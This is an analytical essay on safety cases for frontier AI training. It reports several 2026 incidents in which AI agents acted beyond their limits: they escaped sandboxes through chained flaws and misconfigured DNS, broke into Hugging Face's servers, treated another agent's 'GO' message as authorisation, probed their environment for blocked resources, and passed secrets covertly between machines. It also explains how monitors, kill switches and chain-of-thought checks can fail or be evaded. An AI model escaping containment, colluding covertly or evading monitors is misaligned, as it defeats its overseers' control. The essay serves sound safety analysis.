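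The agents also lacked the production system prompt, the standing instructions that OpenAI's public models receive before a user's request. After the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym tests with that prompt and the software that surrounds its public models. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell by up to a factor of 100.

This is a large effect, but it depends on compliance. If the number of agents on the message board had fallen by the same factor, about 12 of the 1,200 would have remained, and one agent could pass on a way out to all the others. OpenAI also designed the experiment after learning what had gone wrong, so the result is weaker evidence about situations nobody has seen yet.

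The agents' records show how compliance can fail. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Other agents refused to take part. A test of one agent working alone would not have included a message from another agent, so good behaviour in that test would have been weak evidence of how the agents would behave in July.

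METR based its findings about the agents' behaviour on its own analysis of their messages and about 1,300 records of their work. It did not examine OpenAI's plans to fix the problems or confirm the claims in the company's report. The estimates of what the monitor and the system prompt would have achieved therefore come from OpenAI, although the company says that CrowdStrike, a security firm it hired, validated its key findings.

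### More layers and an offline web

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) announced stricter isolation for its research. The company designed the new controls so that breaking into one program or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet. In fault tree terms, it wanted every minimal cut set to contain at least two failures.

According to the technical report, risky code has to run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps the code away from the real one. One set of network controls surrounds the sandbox, and another surrounds the wider group of machines. Further controls are meant to stop a program from changing its own network limits. OpenAI also planned to isolate, restrict or replace the services that remained within reach.

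These measures make an escape harder, but the agents in July had already combined several flaws. Requiring two failures may therefore add little protection if the same agents can cause both. The safety case has to show how hard each layer is to get past, and preferably that once an agent got past one layer, somebody would notice before it got past the next.

OpenAI also removed live internet access from the training of its most advanced models. It built what it calls an "offline world" from saved and indexed web pages, where agents can practise searching, browsing and using applications. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reports that agents still have browsers and coding tools and can communicate only with other agents OpenAI has approved.

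On 20 September, a model found a way out of the offline environment through misconfigured DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for the rest of the month. DNS is easy to leave off a list of channels because people think of it as a way to find a website rather than as a connection.

Even a careful inventory could have missed this route if the engineers had compiled it from the design, which would have shown the route as closed. The inventory has to describe the machines as they are actually configured, and somebody has to keep it up to date. OpenAI had warned in its August technical report that several seemingly unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can together open a security gap. It recommended that companies keep using AI agents to try to break their own defences.

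### What a failed escape attempt shows

During the September pause, OpenAI gave this job to a *red team*, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. The team consisted of agents running on the company's models with the strongest hacking skills. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, OpenAI said the agents found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". But they also found previously unknown software flaws, ways out of virtual machines and hidden ways for agents to communicate. OpenAI used these findings to strengthen its defences and resumed training on 1 October. It now includes this kind of red-teaming in the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can proceed.

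As worded, the result does not rule out a route that would take a lot of work, or an easy route that the monitors would notice. If such a route exists, the safety case depends on somebody stopping the agent in time as well as on the isolation.

A failed attempt shows that this team, with its particular tools, access and computing budget, did not find a way out. The failure is stronger evidence if the team has shown it can find flaws of the relevant kind. OpenAI's red team found serious flaws, so its failure to find an easy, hidden route to the internet is stronger evidence than the same failure by a team that found nothing. But a system with so many flaws may well have others.

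A developer could measure a red team's ability by planting weaknesses and counting how many it finds. The sandbox from July would make a good test, as long as the team had no access to reports of the incident. If the team could not find the flaws that the ExploitGym agents had used, its failure to escape from the new sandbox would be very weak evidence that the new sandbox is secure.

Comparing what two teams find can give a rough idea of how many flaws remain. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws and another finds 10, including six that the first team also found. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so its 10 are probably about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 20. The teams have found 16 between them, leaving about four. This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Two teams of agents running on the same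 model would tend to find and miss the same flaws, which would make the estimate too low.

The evidence also becomes less relevant as the model under training improves. Clymer and colleagues require the red team to be "sufficiently competitive" with the AI systems at finding ways to cause harm. OpenAI can use its best existing models as attackers, but the next training run is meant to produce a better one. A result from the start of the run may no longer hold by the end, so OpenAI is sensible to have reserved computing power for continuous red-teaming. If the red team is made of AI agents, an agent could also find a route and not report it.

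The red team's results also have to match the claim they support. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache* quotes OpenAI's aim of always being able to prevent "unauthorized, arbitrary access to the live internet". A route that carries only a few characters, or reaches only one website, might not count as arbitrary access, but it might still be enough to ask another system for help. The aim also does not cover communication between agents. In one of the red team's tests, agents on separate virtual machines exchanged secrets without a network connection. OpenAI added checks for this to its monitoring system, so the claim that agents cannot coordinate in secret now depends partly on monitoring.

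### The cost of isolation

Clymer and colleagues consider isolation practical and potentially strong, but doubt that it will suit very powerful systems. They argue that an isolated system could not automate half of all cognitive tasks, because most of those tasks require interacting with the world. Blocking a model's access to email, for example, prevents it from sending malicious messages but also from arranging meetings by email.

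Isolation also slows research. OpenAI said in August that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays", and that many training and testing jobs were still waiting to move to safer environments. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports an anonymous OpenAI security engineer's reply to people who kept telling him to unplug the models. He wrote that training requires many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. Each change could add a channel to the inventory.

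Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out that cutting a data centre off from the internet completely would in practice mean moving the research teams inside it. He doubted that the added safety would justify the burden for a company that did this alone. OpenAI's offline training is less drastic because it cuts off only the models and lets the researchers stay where they are. The inventory should therefore also include the systems that researchers use to reach the models.

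Cutting off access can also lead a model to look for another route. On 8 May 2026, during training, an OpenAI agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach because OpenAI had blocked its internet access. It tried to make the package service fetch the files, but failed. OpenAI later found that agents were especially likely to probe their surroundings when a tool or connection they expected was missing. Some agents completed their tasks this way and received a reward, so training in a sandbox with gaps can make a model more likely to look for them.

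The saved copy of the web should reduce this problem by giving agents more of what their tasks require. But no copy contains everything, so developers also need to remove impossible tasks or reward agents for reporting them. OpenAI says it is extending its training to reward agents that identify a broken task, ask for clarification or stop safely.

OpenAI says that training and most testing do not need the live internet, and it plans to keep its most advanced training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". But it builds many of these models for products that browse the web and operate applications for customers. Once a customer connects such a model to the live web, the argument for the training sandbox no longer applies. The developer can still restrict the model to certain websites or withhold permission to make payments, but it has to draw up a new inventory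 of the channels that remain and show that the model cannot cause the harm through them.

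## Monitoring a capability that is left in place

A developer who connects a model to the live web can watch what it does there and stop it if it starts to do something dangerous. This supports a weaker claim than removing the capability would, because the developer accepts that the hazard may begin and claims only that it will end before it does harm.

Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen arguments by how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give, and how well they would work for very powerful systems. Monitoring was among the best three, although none of the sixteen got full marks. Another of the three was "externalized reasoning", which relies on the model writing out its plans.

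### Four conditions

A monitoring argument has to establish four things:

- **Sign:** every route to the harm produces something observable before the harm occurs.
- **Detection:** the monitor picks up the sign.
- **Response:** someone or something acts on the alert.
- **Timing:** detection, decision and shutdown together take less time than the harm.

A drowning child often makes no noise, so the sign may be missing for an adult at the pool who only listens for splashing. Detection fails if the adult is looking at a phone, and response fails if the adult sees the child but thinks the child is playing. An adult who understands at once but is sitting 50 metres away may still arrive too late.

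The sign condition is a necessity premise because it covers every route to the harm, including those nobody has listed. The other three conditions make up the effectiveness premise. If each of the four conditions has a 95% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all four hold is only about 81%.

A working monitor prevents harm only if its alerts lead to action. Axios reports that on 27 June 2026 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by the ExploitGym agents, but the on-call staff let the run continue. The response condition failed, as it did at Knight Capital when nobody acted on the 97 warning emails.

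### How much time a monitor leaves

The timing condition is a simple inequality:

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the monitoring system the company expanded after the Hugging Face incident in July. OpenAI tested the new monitors on the recorded activity of the agents involved. According to Business Today, the monitors in this test raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In September, when a model in training reached the internet through misconfigured DNS, an alert came within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later.

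Someone then has to decide how to respond to an alert. Under a rule that OpenAI published in August, its safety, security and research teams receive the most serious alerts. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Like a safety case, the rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

OpenAI's *Control Room*, announced in November, describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The table shows how these limits apply to both incidents.

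| Step | July incident, replayed | September incident |
|---|---|---|
| From escape to alert | About 30 minutes | Up to 15 minutes |
| From alert to decision | Up to 30 minutes | Up to 30 minutes |
| From decision to last output | Up to 35 seconds | Up to 35 seconds |
| Total | About 61 minutes | About 46 minutes |

In July, this would have left more than 29 hours before the break-in. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI believes its staff could have interrupted the agents well before they reached any outside service.

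The result depends on which harm the safety case addresses. InfoCom describes an OpenAI agent that reached a public chatbot during a training task. If the harm is confidential text leaving the company, a single message may be enough to cause it, and an alert 15 minutes later is too late. Knight Capital's runaway orders lasted about 45 minutes, so a 46-minute procedure would have finished at about the time they ended anyway.

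The totals also depend on someone being on duty to read the alerts. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026) reports that only alerts about the training of the most advanced models can wake staff at any hour. Alerts about other activity go out only during working hours, and OpenAI has switched them off for internal use of its coding agent, Codex, because there would be too many false alarms. If nobody reads a Friday 6 p.m. alert until 9 a.m. on Monday, the delay is 63 hours, about twice the margin in the July replay. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would remove the dependence on office hours, but every unanswered false alarm would stop somebody's work.

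Detection time depends on how often the monitor runs as well as how well it works. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI checks its most advanced training runs and internal Codex use at the end of each agent turn, and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI plans to check them at least every 30 minutes. If the monitor only ran every 30 minutes, activity that began just after a check would go unexamined for half an hour, plus the time the reviewing model took to read the record.

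### What stopping a model leaves running

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how Control Room works. Each research job gets an identification number, which it must send with every request for model output. The software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission, and refuses all further requests once someone has stopped the job. The refusals can take up to 35 seconds to begin because the software stores recent permissions instead of checking every time. If Control Room itself breaks down, every request fails, so a fault stops research rather than leaving a model running unchecked.

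CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the rest of the job may keep running without the model. This matters if the agent has already started a program that needs no further help from it, or has copied one to another company's computers. The July agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. A developer who claims that a shutdown ends the hazard therefore has to show that nothing the agent has started can complete the harm. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has published no independent test of the system and no figures on how often false alerts have stopped jobs.

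### Why a replay is weak evidence

OpenAI developed its new monitors after studying the July incident, so they ought to detect it. The replay shows that the monitors work on one real escape, and a failure would have been alarming. But the replay provides little information about whether they would detect an escape by a different route, which might not produce the same signs.

The recording also can't show how an agent would react to the monitors, and in real use it might behave differently after a pause or a warning. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another kind of replay, which put a model back into situations where it had previously misbehaved and let it act again. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have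 ended every process the model had permission to end, but it timed out. The model did not necessarily repeat its earlier actions, partly because OpenAI could not recreate the situations exactly. This kind of replay is therefore a better test of new behaviour than a recording, but a poorer test of whether the monitors would have caught the original actions.

Both kinds start from incidents that somebody noticed. The incidents that matter most to a safety case, those that left no sign or whose signs nobody recognised, are therefore missing from the collection.

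The September escape is better evidence because it was new and the monitors had to detect it as it happened. But it is only one case, and at 95% confidence, one detection in one attempt is compatible with a monitor that catches as few as 5% of such escapes. Diario TI notes that OpenAI also tests its monitors on simulated attacks and invented records, but has not published the monitors' detection rates. METR and Redwood Research tested an earlier version of the system for three weeks and found gaps in its coverage, most of which OpenAI says it has since fixed.

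### A simple checker for a complex controller

Engineers faced a similar problem before large language models existed. They wanted aircraft and other safety-critical machines to use controllers that were too complex to verify. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes one solution, the Simplex architecture. A complex controller normally runs the machine. A second controller performs less well but is simple enough for engineers to prove that it keeps the machine safe. A checker monitors the machine and switches control to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which the simple controller could not recover.

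Suppose a complex controller drives a cart towards a wall at 4 metres per second. The simple controller can only brake, and slows the cart by 2 metres per second every second. The cart needs v²/2a = 16/4 = 4 metres to stop. If detecting the danger and applying the brake takes 0.1 seconds, the cart travels another 0.4 metres. The checker therefore has to switch controllers while the wall is still at least 4.4 metres away.

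All four monitoring conditions hold in this example, and engineers can check each of them. The cart must pass the 4.4-metre mark before it can hit the wall, so every route to a collision produces a warning sign. A sensor measures the distance, the brake responds automatically, and the calculation guarantees enough time to stop. The checker does not need to determine why the complex controller is driving the cart at the wall.

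For a language model, the brake is the easier part to copy, because stopping the model's output is often safe enough. The distance to the wall has no obvious equivalent, because nobody has a measurement that always shows when a conversation or a series of commands is getting close to harm, whatever the kind of harm. Where the harm is physical, as with RobotCorp's robots, engineers can still put a simple checker on the machine, for example to cut the power when an arm moves too fast near a person.

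### A checker that may be perfect

Suppose a complex controller and its simple checker each fail on 1 in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which they have to act correctly. As with the safety subsystems of a nuclear weapon, an engineer can multiply the two figures to get a joint failure rate of 1 in 1,000,000 only if the failures are independent. They may not be, because situations that cause the controller to fail may also cause the checker to fail.

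Bev Littlewood and John Rushby avoided this problem in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012). Instead of asking how often the checker fails, they ask how likely it is to contain any fault that could ever make it fail. Their bound is:

P(both fail on a demand) ≤ P(the controller fails on it) × P(the checker is not perfect)

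Suppose engineers have proved enough about the checker to be 99% sure it is perfect. Over a million demands, the controller fails about 1,000 times. The checker misses none of these failures if it is perfect and, at worst, all of them if it is not. The expected number of missed failures is therefore at most 1% of 1,000, or 10 in a million demands. The engineers do not have to assume that the checker and the controller fail in different situations, because the calculation already assumes that an imperfect checker misses every controller failure.

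The calculation holds only if the controller is equally likely to fail whether or not the checker is perfect. The engineers' confidence in the two figures may also rest on a shared mistake, such as an error in the document that defines what is safe. If the chance of such a mistake is 1 in 1,000, and the engineers assume it would make both parts fail every time, the bound rises to about 1 in 990. The controller alone would fail on about 1 in 500 demands, so the checker only halves the failure rate instead of reducing it a hundredfold.

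### Why the bound does not carry over to a learned monitor

A learned monitor is a model trained to read what another model writes or does. Its developers usually know that it is imperfect because it misses some cases in tests. The probability that it is imperfect is then 1, so the bound reduces to the failure rate of the monitored model. The bound therefore leaves out any reduction in risk from the monitor, which may still be very useful.

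To estimate how often dangerous actions go undetected, a developer would need the monitor's miss rate on the dangerous actions the model actually takes, which could differ greatly from its average miss rate. Suppose the model acts dangerously on 1 in 1,000 occasions and the monitor misses 1% of dangerous actions in a standard test. Multiplying these rates gives an undetected dangerous action on 1 in 100,000 occasions. If the model's real dangerous actions are unusual and the monitor misses 20% of them, the rate is 1 in 5,000, or 20 times higher.

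The bound assumes that a system does not fail more often when its monitor is imperfect. That is reasonable for a cart, because a fault in its controller has nothing to do with whether the checker works. But a scheming model might misbehave mainly when it has reason to think the monitor will fail, which would break the assumption. This objection would apply even to a learned monitor with no known misses.

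The bound might apply to the part of a monitoring system that stops jobs. Raj reports that OpenAI put Control Room's check where model output is produced because that software has few, uniform paths, whereas research jobs vary and change often. Engineers could plausibly examine the rule "a stopped job gets no more output" and estimate the chance that it has no exceptions. They would still have only a measured detection rate for the learned monitors that trigger the rule.

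### Misses and false alarms over many interactions

Dangerous interactions are rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a model has 10 million interactions, of which 100 are dangerous. A fast check detects 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. A slower check then reviews every flagged interaction, confirms 99% of the real cases and dismisses 99% of the false ones.

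| | After the fast check | After both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous interactions flagged | 99 | 98 |
| Harmless interactions flagged | About 10,000 | About 100 |
| Dangerous interactions missed | 1 | 2 |

With the fast check alone, about 1 alarm in 100 is real, and a person who has dismissed 99 false alarms may well dismiss the next one. Adding the second check leaves about 198 alarms, half of them real, but doubles the number of missed cases. The resulting detection rate of 98% is far too low if a single missed interaction could cause a catastrophe.

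OpenAI's system follows this pattern. First, activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal values, check most activity. A reviewing model then reads what they flag, including the monitored agent's chain of thought and tool use. Next, an investigating agent can read the monitored agent's whole history and run code to check what happened. For sensitive work, a final automated stage compares the record with network logs before the system alerts a person. Reading the whole history matters because OpenAI found that the steps of a long task can each look acceptable but together lead to something nobody would approve.

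OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as generating the model output it covers. Better monitors may need more computing, since monitors built on OpenAI's large GPT-5.6 Sol model detected significantly more than those built on its sister models, Terra and Luna. This was partly because OpenAI had written the monitor's instructions to suit Sol.

Misses are harder to count than false alarms, because interactions that the monitor passes are not normally reviewed. OpenAI sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity that its probes did not flag. If the reviewer finds three dangerous cases in this sample, the probes probably missed about 60 in total. The sample helps estimate the miss rate but offers little protection, because each missed case has only a 1 in 20 chance of being in it.

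Reports of few serious alerts need the same caution. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) describes an earlier OpenAI system that reviewed tens of millions of coding sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI acknowledged it could not yet confidently measure how often this system missed misbehaviour in ordinary use. The absence of top-level alerts therefore does not establish that nothing serious happened.

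### Safeguards against human misuse

Companies also use monitors to stop people from misusing a model. An input classifier examines the user's request, and an output classifier examines the answer, usually as the model writes it. Either can block an answer before the user has read all of it, so timing is less of a problem than with an agent that acts on its own. The main questions are how often the classifiers miss a harmful exchange and how often they block a harmless one.

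OpenAI built a monitor for requests about biological and chemical threats into its o3 and o4-mini models. Liberal.gr (2025), a Greek news site, reports that people spent about 1,000 hours marking unsafe conversations to help develop it. In a simulation of the blocking system, the models refused 98.7% of dangerous requests. OpenAI acknowledged that the test did not cover users who try again with a different request. If each attempt had an independent 1.3% chance of getting through, a user would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 53 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because a user can learn from each refusal, but the company can also notice repeated refusals and close the account.

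Anthropic published figures for both kinds of error in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025). In automated tests, its input and output classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They blocked an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In January 2026, Anthropic described a successor that blocked only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, or about 5,000 exchanges in 10 million. It added about 1% to the cost, mainly because probes that are cheap to run screen every exchange and pass on only the suspicious ones.

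The LessWrong review *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026* compares this Anthropic system with a similar one from Google DeepMind. Anthropic's covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and did well against human attackers. DeepMind's covers hacking, and known jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time with every method tried. Hacking is probably harder to screen because security professionals ask many of the same questions as criminals. A safety case therefore can't use a detection rate from one subject as evidence about another.

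A detection rate also does not measure the risk of harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) proposes a way to connect the two. A hypothetical developer asks a red team to get around the safeguards and measures how much effort this takes. The developer then puts the result into a model of how many people would attempt a harmful project and how many would give up because of the extra effort. The output is an estimate of the remaining harm, which the developer can compare with a limit.

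Suppose the red team needs eight hours to obtain each harmful answer, and a project requires 50 answers. An attacker then faces 400 hours of extra work, which would discourage many people. If someone publishes a jailbreak that cuts the effort to ten minutes per answer, the extra work falls to just over eight hours. The developer's estimate was right when it was made but is now badly out of date. Clymer's group therefore proposes updating the estimate throughout deployment, so that the developer can respond to new attacks. The developer here has about eight hours to notice the jailbreak and block it.

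The weakest part of such a case is the model of human behaviour, because few people have attempted a biological attack and nobody knows how many gave up. The number of hours the red team needs is easier to measure, although a more skilled attacker might need fewer.

### When a model has to write down its reasoning

For an AI agent that might scheme, developers have put much of their hope in the chain of thought. If an agent could not carry out a harmful plan without writing it down, a monitor that reads the writing would have a sign to detect. The argument has three steps:

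1. The harm requires a task that takes many steps of reasoning.
2. The model cannot complete those steps without writing some of them out.
3. A monitor can read the writing and recognise the plan.

The reason for the second step is that a language model's calculation for each token passes through a fixed number of layers. If a chain of reasoning has too many dependent steps to fit in those layers, it has to continue through the tokens the model writes and then reads back. Similarly, most people can multiply 7 by 8 in their heads but need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues made this argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), and warned that changes in how developers train and design models could easily undermine it.

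The necessity argument for monitoring holds that an agent must write out its reasoning to cause a harm, so it covers only harms that are hard enough to require this. Deciding to send one confidential file takes little reasoning, and an agent could do it without writing anything relevant. The argument's second step, that a monitor can read the reasoning, fails if a developer builds models that pass internal values from one step to the next without turning them into words.

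Evidence from 2025 on chain-of-thought monitoring is mixed. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, describes a model that cheated on programming tasks. A monitor that read the model's chain of thought caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only its actions and answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with hints to the answers. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

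The difference in task difficulty probably explains much of the gap. Using a hint takes almost no reasoning, so the model does not have to write about it. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied harder tasks in 2025 and found that models that needed their chain of thought struggled to evade a monitor without substantial help.

Researchers can measure where the boundary lies between easy and hard tasks. In late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tested how well models solve mathematical problems when they must answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems that take a skilled person 3.5 minutes, and that time had been doubling roughly every nine months. It would reach 28 minutes if the trend continued for another 27 months. A safety case that relies on a task being too hard to do without written reasoning therefore needs a new measurement for each new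 model.

Researchers also measure whether a model can control the content of its chain of thought when told to. According to *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions 2.7% of the time, compared with 61.9% for instructions about its final answer. The low rate was reassuring because a model that cannot control its chain of thought on request is less likely to be able to make it misleading.

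### GPT-6 Astra and alarms on internal activity

OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra are less reassuring. The company uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI acknowledges that monitorability has decreased in Astra. If it decreased similarly in future generations, OpenAI expects that it would soon have "significantly reduced confidence" in detecting many kinds of misaligned behaviour with its current systems. Astra has also gained more control over what its chain of thought reveals, according to Diario TI. OpenAI is investigating whether it can reverse this in later models.

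Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, have since proposed that companies agree on limits to the capabilities of their models and show that their safeguards are adequate before a model exceeds one. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants the criteria for exceeding the first limit to focus on whether people can monitor the model, because it has found that monitoring becomes harder as capabilities increase. Under such criteria, a company that could not support the sign condition would have to wait before exceeding the limit.

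If a developer gives a model less reward whenever its chain of thought reveals misconduct, the model may learn to continue the misconduct without mentioning it. OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a training example sets off its monitors, and keeps the example in the training data. This helps keep misconduct visible in the chain of thought, but if the model earned its reward by cheating, training still reinforces the cheating unless the developer also fixes the task or its scoring. The monitors also don't delay the model's actions, so a harmful action may be complete before anyone reads about it.

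Alarms on internal activity are a possible alternative, because a probe reads values inside the model and does not need the model to write anything. OpenAI is investigating this kind of monitoring among the substitutes for reading the chain of thought. The sign condition still applies, but now every route to the harm must produce an internal pattern that the probe can detect. Developers train probes on existing examples of misbehaviour, and OpenAI is still assessing whether its probes can detect unfamiliar kinds.

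The random 5% sample can help answer this question only while there is other evidence of misbehaviour. To decide whether a probe missed something, the reviewing model reads the agent's chain of thought and actions. If the chain of thought contains no trace of a plan and the actions still look harmless, the reviewing model will find nothing wrong, even when the probe has missed misbehaviour.

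## Combining measures and keeping the claim true after changes

Developers rarely rely on a single safeguard. OpenAI trains its models to behave well, runs them in a sandbox and monitors them, so that if one safeguard fails, another may still prevent harm. How much this helps depends on how often the safeguards fail together.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose three safeguards each miss 1 dangerous action in 100. If they fail independently, all three miss the same action 1 time in a million (0.01³). But if a tenth of each safeguard's misses come from a cause that defeats all three, then all three miss about 1 dangerous action in 1,000, which is a thousand times more than if they failed independently.

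This second calculation uses the beta-factor model, which nuclear engineers adopted in the 1970s to assess backup equipment. Beta (β) is the share of a safeguard's failures whose cause also defeats all the others. If each of *n* safeguards fails with probability *Q*, then

P(all fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

In the example, the shared part is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the independent part is 0.009³, which is less than one in a million. The table shows the result for different numbers of safeguards that each miss 1 in 100.

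| Safeguards | No shared causes | 1% of misses shared | 10% of misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

When a tenth of the misses share a cause, a third safeguard adds little and a fourth almost nothing, so the developer would do better to find that cause.

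The model is crude, because a real shared cause might defeat only two of three safeguards. Engineers can estimate beta from records of equipment failures. AI developers have few such records, but they can measure how often their safeguards miss the same attacks. Suppose a developer runs the same 10,000 attacks against two safeguards separately, and each misses 100. About one attack should get past both if the safeguards are independent, and about 11 if a tenth of the misses share a cause. The result applies only to attacks like those in the test. An agent that looks for a weakness common to both safeguards would probably find more overlap than the testers did.

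### Causes that AI safeguards share

A monitor built from the same kind of model as the one it watches may have the same blind spots. Text that misleads one may mislead the other, and a scheming model used as a monitor might let a copy of itself through. OpenAI's reviewers are AI models, and OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, "including defending against other models". The company sees this as a way for safeguards to improve along with the models. But it also uses models to attack its sandboxes, so a flaw common to its models could weaken both containment and monitoring. An older model, or one from another company, would share fewer flaws with the watched model but might catch less.

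Several companies may depend on the same supplier. The 2026 incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google involved one outside contractor's test environment. If a contractor sets up its environment wrongly, every customer's isolation argument can fail for the same reason. If three companies report no escapes from such an environment, their reports are not three independent confirmations that it is safe. A company can protect itself by putting its own network barrier around the contractor's environment and testing that barrier separately.

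A wrong estimate of the model's ability can make every layer fail. Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) describes an imaginary model whose developers cannot rule out that it could cause a catastrophe, deliberately underperform on tests and undermine monitoring. (ASL-4 is one of Anthropic's safety levels.) If developers underestimate such a model, they may build too weak a sandbox, choose too weak a red team and trust a monitor that the model can evade. If, for example, there is a 1 in 50 chance of a mistake so serious that none of the safeguards would stop the model, the chance that the whole arrangement fails is at least 1 in 50, however good the figures for the separate layers look. Unlike an occasional shared miss, this mistake would affect every dangerous action the model took.

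Rushing to meet a launch date can have a similar effect, because it may shorten the testing of all the safeguards at once. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued in October 2026 that the company's rush from launch to launch leaves too little time for care. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he wants AI companies to have the redundancy of nuclear plants and busy airports, but blames their culture more than a lack of rules. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

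Engineers can remove some shared causes of failure by design. OpenAI built Control Room, the system that stops a model's output, to keep working when other systems fail. The September escape is some evidence that two of the company's layers can fail separately, since the DNS mistake defeated the sandbox but not the monitor.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI published its guidelines for training safety cases eight days after that escape. They cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of a model by staff or customers. The table draws on two accounts, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express and *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* by the blogger thezvi. The last column relates each part to the three premises of an absence claim.

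| Part | What OpenAI asks for | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Clean the training tasks, penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and set limits on how far a model may recognise tests | Effectiveness: the model does not try to escape or cheat |
| Containment | Attack the sandbox with versions of the model in training, and attack every service the model can touch, including saved web pages | Necessity and effectiveness: engineers know every route out and have closed it |
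| Monitoring | Run a live monitor that misses little, alert a person on call, and pause a dangerous run automatically | Effectiveness: someone or something stops the model in time |
| Operations | Record dissent, list the remaining risks, and keep the ability to return to an earlier version of the model | Necessity and persistence: people look for missing routes and can undo a bad change |
| Investigation | Find the root cause of each incident and publish the findings | Persistence: engineers correct the argument when events contradict it |

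Every deliberate escape requires the model to try, so alignment would block all of those routes in a fault tree at once. But the evidence for alignment comes from the model's behaviour in tests, which is why OpenAI wants limits on the model's ability to recognise when it is being tested.

Two of the guidelines help to keep the layers independent. OpenAI does not want automated graders to see a model's chain of thought, because rewarding or penalising it could make the model harder to monitor. OpenAI also recommends storing records of the agents' activity where nobody can alter them, because an agent that could edit its own record might defeat both the monitor and the later investigation.

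thezvi would add that an attempt should count as an incident even if a safeguard prevents it or the model abandons it for strategic reasons. This seems right, because each layer can hide the failure of another. A company that counts only completed escapes will learn that its alignment training has failed only when the sandbox fails too.

He also worries about relying on lists of risks, and doubts that even full compliance would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He still thinks compliance would be a great improvement on current practice.

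### From the laboratory to the customer

In November 2026, OpenAI described how the balance between its safeguards changes as a model moves from research to use by its own staff and then to public release. The company groups these safeguards into four layers: alignment, sandboxing, blocks on particular actions, and monitoring. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Layers that matter most | What the safety case mainly has to show |
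|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Sandboxes without live internet access | Sandboxing and monitoring | Engineers have found and closed every route out |
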